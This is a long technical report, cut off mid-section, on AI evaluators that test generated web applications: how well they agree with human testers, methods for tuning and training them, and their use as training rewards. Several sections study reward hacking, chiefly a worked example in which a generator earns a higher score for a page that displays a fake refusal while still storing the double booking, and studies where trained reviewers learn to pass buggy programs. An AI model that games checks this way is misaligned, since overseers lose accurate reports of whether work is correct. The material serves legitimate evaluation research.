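*Vibe Code Bench* compares evaluators directly with people. Its workflows are fixed lists of small steps, such as publishing a post and checking that it appears in the feed, so neither the model nor the person has to decide what to test. The researchers took six specifications and had three models build each one, which gave 18 applications and 1,401 steps. Two people tested each application by hand, without seeing its code or knowing which model had built it. Four models then carried out the same steps in a browser:

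| Evaluator | Average agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The human reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps, and the three best evaluators came within a few percentage points of that rate. The study does not correct these figures for chance. It also compares verdicts on single steps, while the benchmark passes or fails whole workflows. A typical workflow has about ten steps, and two wrong verdicts are enough to fail a workflow that works.

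### The GPT-5.2 result

The paper does not explain why GPT-5.2 agreed with people so rarely. Random mistakes are an unlikely cause, because an evaluator that tossed a coin for each step would agree with people about half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on 86.4% of steps, and the published rates imply that GPT-5.2 also gave the opposite verdict to theirs on about two-thirds of those steps.

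GPT-5.2's verdicts must therefore have been skewed in one direction, most likely because it marked nearly every step as failed. If an evaluator marks every step as failed, its agreement with a person equals the share of steps that the person marked as failed. A share of about 36% is plausible here, since the three models that built these applications passed only 32% to 54% of workflows on the full test.

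Two details fit this explanation. The benchmark counts a workflow as failed if the evaluator stops without returning its verdicts in the required format. GPT-5.2 also cost only $0.093 per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cheaper tokens may account for part of that difference, but many runs ending early would also lower the cost. The explanation is still an inference, because the paper does not report how many steps GPT-5.2 failed or how many of its runs ended early.

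GPT-5.2 could operate a browser. As a builder in the same benchmark, it averaged 26 browser calls per application and tied for third among 16 models. The 36.1% figure probably reflects a bad match between the model and the testing software, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is a poor judge. It is a good reason to test any new combination of model and browser tool on a few pages with known faults before relying on it.

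### Repeated tests of the same application

The researchers also measured how much the evaluator's scores vary. They kept 18 applications unchanged and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 test each one five times. The average score for each builder's applications had a standard error of 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points. When the builders made each application five times from the same specification and the evaluator tested each version once, the standard error was 3.5 to 5.0 points. Depending on the builder, 74% to 93% of the variation came from the building and the rest from the testing.

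Rerunning the evaluator would therefore seldom change which of two models scores higher, unless their scores are close. But consistent results can still be wrong, because an evaluator may miss the same fault every time. The average over many workflows can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, which matters because a harness acts on the individual verdicts.

### Browser use by the builders

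*Vibe Code Bench* also provides some evidence that builders do better when they test their own work. Across the 16 models, the number of browser calls during building correlated with the share of workflows that passed at r = 0.72 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none). Controlling for building time did not change the correlation. GPT-5.2 made nearly three times as many browser calls as the related model GPT-5.2-Codex and passed 53.5% of workflows, compared with 37.9%.

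This does not prove that self-testing is sufficient, or even that it caused the better results. A stronger model may write better code and also test more. A builder whose application never starts has little to test in a browser. Builders could also use the browser to look up documentation, so not every call was a test. Three of the weaker models could not use images from the browser. In a small experiment on 20 applications, turning off image input lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's.

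Every builder was also told to test its application before submitting it. The best builder, GPT-5.3-Codex, still failed 38% of the workflows when the separate evaluator ran them. It may have noticed some of those faults and been unable to fix them, but it evidently missed many others in its own testing.

### Three-way verdicts on growing applications

*EvoWeb* tests applications that coding agents extend over ten successive requests. After each follow-up request, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluator runs five short browser tests and scores each as a pass, partial pass or fail. Three of the tests cover the new feature. The fourth, the integration test, usually checks that the new feature works with an earlier one, and the fifth repeats a test from an earlier request.

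Engineers checked 300 of these verdicts, without seeing the evaluator's answer. They gave exactly the same answer in 87.7% of cases, for a kappa of 0.72:

| Engineers' verdict | Evaluator: fail | Evaluator: partial | Evaluator: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Partial | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Pass | 4 | 4 | 204 |

If a harness had accepted only full passes, the evaluator would have wrongly passed 17 of the 88 tests that did not fully succeed (19%) and wrongly failed 8 of the 212 that did (4%). The browser agent in *WebDevJudge* had the same false pass rate in 2025 but wrongly failed 30% of working features. The two studies used different tests, but the comparison suggests that evaluators have become much less likely to fail a working feature because they had trouble using it.

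The evaluator was slightly lenient on integration tests, giving them an average score of 0.77 out of 1, while the engineers gave 0.72. The engineers scored tests of new features higher, at 0.775, but the evaluator gave both kinds of test the same average, so it missed a weakness in how features worked together. For example, an integration test on a booking page might cancel a booking and then check that the room search lists the room as free. An evaluator that stopped at the cancellation message would miss a fault in the search.

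The 87.7% figure favors the evaluator for two reasons. The engineers worked mainly from the evaluator's own screenshots and recorded actions, whereas the reviewers in *Vibe Code Bench* used the applications themselves. The researchers had also inspected about 200 earlier test runs and ruled out tests that the evaluator could not perform, including any that involved dragging, hovering or sliders. Several faults in Rajasekaran's applications at Anthropic, such as the fill tool that colored only two tiles, appear only when a user drags.

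The choice of model affected how strict the evaluator was. When the researchers regraded eight builders' applications with three other models as evaluators, the average grade ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, but only two or three of the 28 pairs of builders changed order. Differences in strictness therefore matter less for a benchmark that ranks builders than for a harness, where a stricter evaluator will send more pages back for repair.

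### Reasoning effort

How long a model reasons can matter as much as which model a developer chooses. *WebGameBench* compared an evaluator's labels with human reviews of 43 browser games. The evaluator, running on GPT-5.4, played each game and labeled it excellent, usable or unusable. Two people tested each game independently. The researchers repeated the evaluation at three reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons.

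The evaluator agreed with people on whether a game was usable at all in 66.7% of cases at medium effort, 82.1% at high effort and 85.0% at the highest effort. Each game accounts for more than two percentage points, so the last improvement amounts to about one game. The improvement from medium to high is more convincing, and many developers could get it easily by changing a setting.

Even at the highest effort, the evaluator and human testers agreed on the three-way label only 50.0% of the time. The main disagreement was over 12 games that people called excellent and the evaluator called usable. The evaluator may have been stricter rather than wrong in some of these cases, since it worked through a detailed specification and people may have overlooked small departures from it. Either way, it was much better at judging whether a game was playable than how good it was.

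### Recent models on clear-cut tests

The best results on written tests date from October 2026. For *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 real bugs from 200 open-source web applications, along with the change that fixed each bug. They wrote two browser tests for each. The first reproduces the steps that expose the bug, and the second checks that nearby features still work. An ideal evaluator would report that the first test fails on every buggy version and passes on every repaired version, and that the second passes on both.

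The researchers ran three evaluators three times each, two on GPT-5.6 Luna and one on Claude Sonnet 5. All three came within one percentage point of the ideal on both tests. The cheapest cost 16 cents per task and the most expensive cost $3.84, but there was no meaningful difference in accuracy.

These tests left little doubt about the correct verdict, because the researchers had reproduced every bug by hand, chosen bugs that any user would agree needed fixing, and written out what counted as a pass. The Universal Verifier wrongly rejected about a third of successful runs, but its task was harder because it could not operate the website and people often disagreed about the runs it judged. With recent models, much of the remaining disagreement between evaluators and people therefore probably comes from vague criteria and borderline results, at least on pages that a model can operate by clicking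 and typing.

### Writing the checklist as well

All of these evaluators received their tests or a detailed specification. In *WebTestBench*, Kong and colleagues measured how a model performs when it has to work out what to test from a user's short request. They used the app builder Lovable to make 100 applications, including shops, dashboards and booking systems. People wrote 1,750 checks for these applications and found that 448 failed.

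Each model first wrote a checklist from the user's request without opening the application, then went through the checklist in a browser and marked each item as passed or failed. Another model matched these items to the human checks, so the researchers could score the checklist separately from the testing. They scored the checklist by coverage, the share of human checks it included, and the testing by its F1 score for defects.

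None of the ten models reached an F1 of 30%. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 26.4%. It covered 63% of the checks and found a third of the defects, but only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real. About a quarter of all the checks failed, so GPT-5.1's defect reports were right about as often as reports on randomly chosen checks would have been. A tester that reported every check as a defect would have had an F1 of about 40%, though it would be useless because it could never accept a working feature.

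The models mostly listed checks for obvious features. GPT-5.1's list included 76% of the checks on basic functions but only 51% of those on constraints, such as a rule against double booking. No model covered more than 54% of the constraints.

### Results with the checklist supplied

Kong and colleagues also gave four of the models the human checklist, so that they only had to carry it out. The two strongest improved a great deal:

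| | GPT-5.1, own list | GPT-5.1, human list | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own list | Claude Sonnet 4.5, human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 33.3% | 63.4% | 19.7% | 47.4% |
| Precision | 25.8% | 47.0% | 32.1% | 61.0% |
| F1, all checks | 26.4% | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% |
| F1, constraints only | 26.9% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 66.7% |

Each figure is an average over applications, so F1 does not follow exactly from the precision and recall above it.

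Evaluation of constraints improved the most. A broken constraint is usually easy to see once tested, because the outcome is clear: for example, the page either accepts a second booking or refuses it. Models often leave constraints off their own lists of criteria, so constraints are the most worth writing down in advance.

Missing items explain only part of the loss. If GPT-5.1 had left out checks at random, it would have covered 63% of the defects and caught 63% of those, or about 40% of the total, but it found 33%. The same calculation gives 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found only 20%. The models' own lists therefore seem to have been weakest where the applications were faulty. One possible reason is the kind of shared blind spot described earlier, since a model had also built the applications. The models may also have written vaguer tests than people did, so a faulty page could pass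 a model's check even when that check matched the right human one.

Some features of the study put the models at a disadvantage. Their instructions limited each checklist to 20 items, and the models whose lists the researchers counted came close to that limit. The people who wrote the human checks could revise them after using the application, while the models wrote theirs without seeing it. The models also had to judge pages from their text and structure, without screenshots, and they received no credit for finding a real defect that was missing from the human list.

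False alarms were common even with the human checklist. GPT-5.1's precision was 47.0%, so just over half of the defects it reported were not real. If a generator acted on every report, about half of its repairs would be to features that already worked.

### Bug hunting with current models

In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues tested whether current models can find bugs with only a hint about where to look. Each agent received an application's code, a running copy with a browser, and one sentence asking it to find and fix problems in a particular area, such as how users share boards. An agent succeeded if its changes fixed the known bug without breaking nearby features.

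The best of 15 agents, running on Grok 4.6, succeeded on 59.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on 56.5%, and nine agents succeeded on fewer than half. When the researchers described the bug instead of only naming the area, each of the five agents they retested repaired it in about 96% of tasks, up from between 35.0% and 51.5%.

To see where the agents went wrong, the researchers had a model read their trajectories and judge how far each had got:

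| Stage reached | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found the faulty feature | 75.4% |
| Identified the faulty behavior | 50.0% |
| Found the cause | 43.8% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |
| Fixed the bug and kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

After reaching the right feature, agents most often failed at identifying the faulty behavior. Some never performed the action that exposed the bug. Others performed it and saw the result but did not recognize it as wrong. In Focalboard, a project management application, a board that one user shared did not appear in the other user's sidebar. Exposing this bug takes nine steps and two accounts. All four agents that the researchers examined closely got as far as the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 recognized the bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided that the empty sidebar was intended, because the application's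 unit tests did not expect the sidebar to change.

An evaluator with the criterion "a shared board appears in the recipient's sidebar" would probably have caught this bug. Claude Opus 5's mistake also shows a risk of letting an evaluator read the generator's unit tests. If the generator misunderstood a requirement, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding and make the fault look deliberate.

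### More testing and better-chosen tests

Among the agents whose tool use the researchers could count, the share of turns that involved the browser ranged from 17% to 62% and had no clear relationship to success. Qwen 3.8 Max performed 517 browser actions per task and succeeded on 28.0% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 used the browser in a quarter of its turns and succeeded on 56.5%. The lack of a clear relationship is another reason for caution about the correlation in *Vibe Code Bench*. Three agents that worked on 40 of the tasks improved when their time limit rose from 20 to 40 minutes but did not improve further with more time, and the sample was too small to be certain of the initial improvement.

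The agents had browser tools but rarely used them unless told to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser on only 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. They read code and sent requests to the server instead. Their success rates fell from 42.0% to 39.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 43.5% to 31.5% for GLM 5.3.

Some faults appear only in states that users rarely reach. The evaluator in *WebGameBench* can create such a state, for example by changing a game's stored score to just below the target. It must confirm that the change took effect, then perform the final action as a player would. In a game similar to Tetris, the evaluator used this method to find that reaching the target score did not start the next level. In a mining game, the hook swung too fast for the evaluator to make steady progress by playing normally, so it set up a completed level and found that items the player had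 bought disappeared before the next level.

### Defects that the benchmarks do not count

An agent that scores low on finding known bugs may still have found others. Yao and colleagues track one bug per application, so an agent that fixed five other real bugs but missed that one would fail the task. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search 20 code repositories for bugs and found that they tend to report different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. These agents audited code without operating the programs, but agents that operate them may well show the same tendency.

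Recall, the share of real bugs that an evaluator finds, ignores false alarms. *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in games, uses it as the main measure on the grounds that human reviewers can easily discard a mistaken report, whereas a missed bug may reach players. This makes sense when a person reads the reports, but in an automatic harness the generator may act on every report, including the mistaken ones.

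A developer can reduce false alarms by running the same search several times and keeping only the findings that recur. *PROBE* shows that this raises precision but lowers recall. Repeating the search also multiplies the cost, and it does not remove false alarms that the model raises every time. Each run also needs the clean starting point described earlier, which in *GUITestScape* includes system settings as well as the application's data.

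### Why the two kinds of study differ so much

Part of the gap between agreement of nearly 90% and an F1 below 30% comes from the difference between the measures. Most checks pass, and agreement includes every working feature that the evaluator accepts, while F1 for defects leaves these out. With the human checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 of 49.2% corresponds to the right verdict on roughly 79% of all checks. Converting agreement to F1 leaves a larger gap, since the 300 verdicts in *EvoWeb* have an F1 of 85% if anything short of a full pass counts as a defect.

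*EvoWeb* also used a newer model and short tests designed so that the evaluator could perform them, each in a new browser session. Kong and colleagues instead had each model work through an entire checklist in one long run, and saw models lose track of earlier steps and repeat actions as the record of the run grew. These differences help explain why scores stayed low even when the models received the human checklist.

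*SWEeper-Bench* largely removes these complications because it used GPT-5.6 Luna in both roles on the same 200 bugs. When the model was given written steps and the expected result, its verdicts were within one percentage point of ideal. When it was given only the name of a product area, it found and fixed the known bug in 42.0% of cases. Difficulty fixing bugs explains little of the difference, since the model succeeded on 96.0% of tasks when it received a description of the bug. It failed mainly because it didn't run the right test or didn't recognize that the result was wrong.

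The gap may be a different size for a newly generated application. These bugs had survived in widely used software, and the researchers chose ones that were hard to find. A first build is likely to contain many more obvious faults, like the game that ignored the keyboard, which an evaluator could find without a written test.

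## Methods for tuning an evaluator

Claude was a poor tester before Rajasekaran tuned it, and even recent models overlook faults they haven't been told to check for. A developer can improve an evaluator by rewriting its instructions, giving it scored examples, testing each change against human labels, or training the model itself. Rewriting instructions takes only a few builds and some patience, but training the model takes hundreds of tasks with known outcomes.

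### Reading the logs

Rajasekaran's method at Anthropic was to read the evaluator's logs, look for verdicts that differed from his own, and change the instructions. With two added precautions, the procedure is:

1. Run the evaluator on a few builds and save its full log.
2. Test the same criteria by hand, and write down each verdict before reading the evaluator's.
3. Where the two verdicts differ, find the point in the log where the evaluator went wrong.
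4. Change the instructions to prevent that kind of mistake.
5. Run the evaluator on the same builds again, check that it still gets the other criteria right, and repeat.

The precautions are the written verdicts in step 2 and the recheck in step 5. Without the written verdicts, the evaluator's explanation could sway the developer, as the Universal Verifier's reasoning may have swayed some annotators.

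Rajasekaran's early logs showed two main faults. The evaluator would find a real problem, conclude that it didn't matter, and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. These faults need different corrections. If the log records a double booking, for example, and the verdict is still "pass", the evaluator needs a rule that any departure from the expected result fails the criterion, however minor it seems. If the evaluator never attempted a double booking, it needs a list of things to try, such as repeating each successful action with conflicting data, because a stricter rule for verdicts won't help.

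The wording of a correction also matters. In experiments by Rosset and colleagues, asking the model whether a reasonable user would call the result useful worked better than telling it to be reasonable about minor issues. Their instructions grew so long that the model sometimes ignored existing rules. They partly solved this by making the model report, before giving a verdict, how certain named rules applied.

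Rajasekaran needed several rounds of tuning before the evaluator's verdicts seemed reasonable. The method takes few resources and shows why a verdict was wrong, but it relies on one person's judgment and doesn't measure overall accuracy.

### Scored examples

Written criteria don't define what a 6 out of 10 for originality looks like. Rajasekaran showed the evaluator examples with detailed score breakdowns. A developer can do the same by choosing a few finished pages of different quality, scoring each one on every criterion with a short reason, and adding the pages, scores and reasons to the evaluator's instructions. The developer should then score some other pages and compare those scores with the evaluator's.

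Rajasekaran reported that the examples brought the scores closer to his preferences and reduced their drift from round to round. Drift mattered in that loop because the generator kept or abandoned a design based on the trend in its scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives a likely reason examples help: a judge may rate the same response differently depending on what else it has seen. Fixed examples give it the same point of comparison every time.

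The measured benefit of annotated examples varies by model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gave four small models five examples per criterion. Agreement with the reference labels rose by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three of them. The fourth model's overall agreement barely changed, although it rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The test used only 44 cases, so these figures are very uncertain.

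*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that examples made almost no difference to how well larger models checked computer tasks. Adding two examples raised GPT-5.4's average agreement with the true outcomes by 0.6 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 1.0. But those examples only showed how to write criteria and contained no verdicts or scores, so the result is only weak evidence about Rajasekaran's method.

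Criteria can also steer the generator's style, as the phrase "museum quality" did in Rajasekaran's loop. The extra weight on originality led to riskier work. A developer who wants examples to affect only the scoring can keep them out of the generator's instructions, although the evaluator's critiques may still convey some of the same preferences.

Scores can shift again when the evaluator's model changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tried to convert old scores to new ones using 40 items that both versions had scored. The conversion helped modestly with a Qwen judge but made results worse with a Gemma judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) fitted a correction to a cheap judge's scores on 600 items and tested it on another 600, using a stronger judge as the reference. Subtracting a constant removed most of the error because the cheap judge consistently scored too high. However, its verbosity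 scores carried almost no information, so no correction could make them useful.

An evaluator that stays the same can still come to agree less with people as the cases it sees change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". For example, an evaluator tuned on booking pages might drift when users start asking for games. Repeatedly recalibrating the prompt can restore agreement, at some cost. A developer can detect both drift and changes caused by model updates by keeping a set of scored pages, adding recent ones, and rerunning the evaluator on them after every update.

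### Tuning against human labels

A larger set of labeled cases shows whether a change that fixed one verdict has made others wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the basic loop. The developer runs the judge on items that experts have scored, calculates how often and by how much its scores differ from theirs, studies the mismatches, changes the prompt and repeats.

Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier in a similar way. Over three weeks, the first author ran 32 experiments and compared each version's verdicts with human labels on 140 recorded runs. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. By the end, the verifier had about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions.

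The biggest gains came from changes to the whole design, described earlier, and from general rules that the expert drew from many cases. For example, the verifier kept marking runs as failures over trivial points, such as when an agent did not distinguish an apartment from a rental unit. The expert concluded that the verifier should separate minor flaws from critical failures. That rule corrected many verdicts at once.

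The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could do this work. They deleted the instructions, left the code in place, and gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, the high-level design principles. Its goal was to maximize kappa without raising the false pass rate, and the system automatically undid any change that raised that rate. A second agent checked that the first was not copying test cases into the instructions.

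The agent took about a day, or 5% of the expert's time, and reached what the researchers call 70% of the expert's quality. Its kappa leveled off at around 0.55, which is nearly 80% of the expert's 0.7, so the 70% figure is rough.

In a separate trial, the agent started from the expert's finished version and raised kappa above the expert's best. That version still needed mostly small corrections, which the agent was good at making. In one, it added an instruction for the verifier to test exactly what the user had asked, because a count of remote job postings, for example, doesn't show how many people work remotely. The most effective correction gave the rubric score to the step that judges the outcome and required that step to identify a specific critical fault before rejecting a run that had scored at least 95%.

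The agent started without instructions, so it had to turn general principles into a working design, and small corrections were not enough. It analyzed the runs less deeply than the expert and usually responded to a single failure by adjusting a threshold or tightening a phrase. The rule for undoing changes may also have held it back. A major redesign might let one more failed run through at first, and the system would discard the redesign before the agent could fix the problem. The study did not test this explanation.

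The second trial also shows how easily chance can mislead this kind of tuning. After measuring the starting version, the agent ran 11 experiments. It kept the changes from four, discarded those from six, and used the remaining one to rerun the current version unchanged. The rerun got a kappa of 0.64, which showed that an earlier gain had been partly luck. Identical instructions could produce a kappa from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent then retried changes it had discarded two experiments earlier and kept them.

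False passes decided four of the six rejections. The published rates imply that the verifier passed only two or three failed runs in each of those experiments. Because so few cases can decide the result, a developer should run each version several times before deciding whether to keep it.

### Weighing false passes against false fails

Kappa takes no account of what each error costs. Suppose a developer tests a lenient and a strict version of an evaluator on 100 criteria, 20 of which are unmet. Each false fail costs $5 in unnecessary repairs. The numbers are invented:

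| | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 8 | 3 |
| False fails | 4 | 16 |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Total cost if a false pass costs $10 | $100 | $110 |
| Total cost if a false pass costs $100 | $820 | $380 |

The strict version prevents five false passes but adds 12 false fails, so it is cheaper when a false pass costs more than 2.4 times (12/5) as much as a false fail, or more than $12 here. Kappa is higher for the lenient version in both cases.

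The best choice can change as the generator improves. If only 10 of the 100 criteria were unmet and both versions kept the same error rates, the strict version would prevent 2.5 false passes on average and add 13.5 false fails. The strict version would then be justified only if a false pass were at least 5.4 times as harmful as a false fail.

The right balance also depends on who reads the reports. Because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in OpenAI's code reviewer to reduce false alarms. They recommend favoring recall over fewer false alarms in a checker that helps train a code generator. False alarms in an automatic harness still cause needless repairs, even though they don't annoy anyone.

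If the evaluator gives numerical scores, the developer can adjust the balance between false passes and false failures by moving the pass mark. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical method for setting an upper limit on the share of successful runs that a verifier wrongly flags. The developer also needs a rule for undecided cases. *VeriCUA* (2026), which covers a different verifier, points out that counting these cases as failures can reject more good work but adds no false passes.

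### Why a held-out test set is needed

A developer who tries many versions of an evaluator on the same cases will tend to choose one that was lucky on those cases. Suppose 20 versions each judge 85% of criteria correctly on average, and the developer tests them all on the same 100 criteria. If their errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 91% on those criteria but about 85% on new ones. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

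The remedy is to set aside some labeled cases and use them only to test the final version. Setting aside whole applications is best, because criteria for the same page often depend on the same code. If the developer changes the instructions after seeing the results, those cases are no longer a fair test, and the next version needs new ones.

The Universal Verifier did somewhat worse on cases outside its development set. It passed 8% of the failed runs in a set labeled by outside annotators, compared with 1% in the development set. The outside set came from a different benchmark, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. The automated agent's improvement on the expert's version is harder to assess, because the researchers measured it on the same 140 runs that guided the changes.

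### Planted defects

Human labels are expensive, and people miss faults too. A developer can get more certain labels by planting a defect in a working application, then check whether the evaluator finds it. In the booking page, for example, the developer could delete the rule that blocks overlapping requests.

*WitnessGym* (2026) gives a model instructions for planting bugs. The model must change the program itself, not its tests or configuration, and the change must be small, realistic and in the style of the existing code. The model must then run a given command and confirm that the command fails because of the new bug. Without this check, the planted change might have no effect, and the developer would count the evaluator's correct "pass" as a mistake. For evaluators that use a browser, Teoh (*WebTestPilot*, 2026) planted bugs in four live web applications and wrote 100 test requirements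 for them.

A developer can measure false passes by planting defects, but measuring false fails also requires changes that should not affect the verdict, such as renaming the "Reserve" button "Book". *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its verifier both ways, by making some changes to correct runs that keep them correct and others that break them.

The main weakness of planted defects is that they may not resemble real ones. Deleting a rule from a finished page leaves the rest of the design intact, while a generator that omits the rule may have built the whole page without it. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in machine-learning research, warns that models trained on such examples may learn to spot signs of the planting. It also warns that accuracy on these examples doesn't show how much harm a judge would cause in practice, because nobody knows how common the flaws are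 in real research.

Real bugs with known fixes, such as the 200 that Yao and colleagues collected, are a useful supplement. The researchers suggest that their checks for these bugs could also be used to reward good testing during training.

### Training the evaluator

Training changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. The simplest approach is to train the model to imitate good judging. *Dockerless* (2026) had a teacher model investigate proposed code changes and give verdicts, then trained a verifier on only the investigations whose verdict matched the result of real tests.

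With reinforcement learning, the model makes its own judgments, a program scores them, and training makes the decisions that led to high scores more likely. Wang and colleagues combined both approaches in their verifier, which checks whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. A model called the Judge lists conditions for success and decides whether the existing screenshots settle them. If they don't, another model, the Probe, operates the application to find the missing evidence. The researchers trained only the Judge, first on about 1,270 examples from Kimi K2.6 and then by reinforcement learning on 280 desktop tasks. The rewards were:

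| Judge's verdict | Without using the Probe | After using the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These rewards train the Judge to use the Probe only when a verdict from the screenshots alone is too likely to be wrong. If the Judge has probability q of being right from the screenshots, its expected reward for an immediate verdict is 1.7q − 0.7. If using the Probe would make it right 90% of the time, its expected reward for using the Probe is 0.6. Using the Probe is therefore better when q is below about 76%.

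The table below shows how often the verdicts matched the true outcomes. The trained Judge was a small model with 4 billion parameters:

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Small model, after training | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained for this task | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |

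Wang and colleagues conclude that checking strategy matters more than model size. The averages support this, but GPT-5.4 was as good as the trained model on desktop tasks and far better than the small model before training. The training included only desktop tasks. It helped most on those and least on web tasks, where the trained Judge was still wrong more than a third of the time. A developer should therefore not expect a Judge trained on desktop software to evaluate web applications well.

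Some of what the Judge learned would also work as written instructions. To check that every slide in a presentation had notes, the trained Judge looked for one slide without them and stopped when it found one. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained Judge also told the Probe where to look. In one case, the Probe found a setting in two steps when given the name of the menu that contained it, but stopped after nine steps without finding it when the menu wasn't named.

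In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests for software repairs. The model was given the bug report and the faulty program, but never the proposed repair. A test received no reward unless it failed on the faulty program and passed on a known good repair. It then received more reward for correctly sorting other repairs into good and bad ones, so a test that rejected every repair could not score well. Training raised the share of tests that met the basic requirement from 22.2% to 62.2%.

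A repair agent solved 61.2% of the problems without tests, but only 57.3% with tests from the untrained model. With tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 65.3%. The researchers also trained the repair agent, which then solved 68.3% without tests and 72.6% with tests from the trained model. These tests ran code directly rather than through a browser, but an evaluator that sends a generator false reports could do similar harm.

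A badly chosen reward can make an evaluator useless. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to review short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward b, because tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. The verdict "buggy" earned r if the model supplied an input that exposed the bug, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug in a faulty program earns p × r on average. When p × r is less than b, the model earns more by calling every program correct.

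The models behaved much as expected from this comparison. When p × r was 0.95 times b, both learned to pass almost every buggy program. When it was twice b, they still recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. When it was three times b, they found most of the bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. These were mostly single runs, so the exact limits are uncertain.

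Correct programs are as important in training as programs with planted bugs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the models on buggy programs alone, it called every correct program buggy within 30 steps.

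## Experiments that use the evaluator as a training signal

In a harness, an evaluator's verdicts improve one piece of work. If the evaluator reports that a booking page allows double bookings, the generator edits that page, but the booking page it writes for the next user may have the same fault. A developer can also use the verdicts as rewards to train the generator, so that its first drafts contain fewer such faults. Training changes the generator's weights, which affects every later request.

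### Why training puts more pressure on an evaluator

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator makes several attempts at the same request, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a generator builds five booking pages. Four score 60. The fifth scores 80 because it displays a refusal when someone requests an overlapping time, but it still stores the booking. The average is 64 and the standard deviation is 8, so the fifth page has an advantage of (80 − 64) / 8 = +2 and the others have −0.5 each. Training will therefore make the generator more likely to produce pages with the fake refusal.

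This is reward hacking, raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The same false pass would spoil one page in a harness, but in training it changes how the generator builds later pages. Two of the training experiments described below also scored about 3,200 pages each, while the evaluator of Anthropic's music program ran three tests. If one page in a hundred exploited a weakness by chance, training would reward that exploit about 32 times, even if it never became more common.

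Other errors matter less in training. If the evaluator had scored all five pages 10 points too low, their advantages would be the same. In a harness with a fixed pass mark, the same low scores could send good pages back for needless repairs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how a judge's errors grow when a model is trained on its scores. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers against rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. During training, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply while the panel's leveled off. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine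 and from 63% to 75% in science.

With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. But a better judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original model's but less accurate and less concise, and judges that worked without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers.

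### The Qwen Team's static judge

*The Verification Horizon* describes two judges that the Qwen Team developed for training models to build web pages. The static judge reads a page's source code and looks at screenshots, then gives each checklist item a score from 0 to 10. The checklists for 671 tasks averaged 25.9 items, and 38% of the items concerned whether features worked.

Two judge models scored pages built by eight generators. Stricter instructions lowered the scores and spread them out but did not change the ranking of the generators. Letting the judges reason for longer changed scores by less than 0.6 points. The rankings resembled those from human ratings. The published correlation for the better judge, Qwen3.6-Max, implies that it put about 25 of the 28 pairs of generators in the same order as people did.

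The judges did much worse on individual pages. When they compared two generators' pages for the same task, they agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. The team does not explain how it counted ties. If a tie was a third possible verdict, random guessing would agree about a third of the time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can produce a good ranking from weak judgments, but training compares single attempts at the same request, so it depends on the individual judgments.

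### The interactive judge

The team's second judge runs the page, in four steps:

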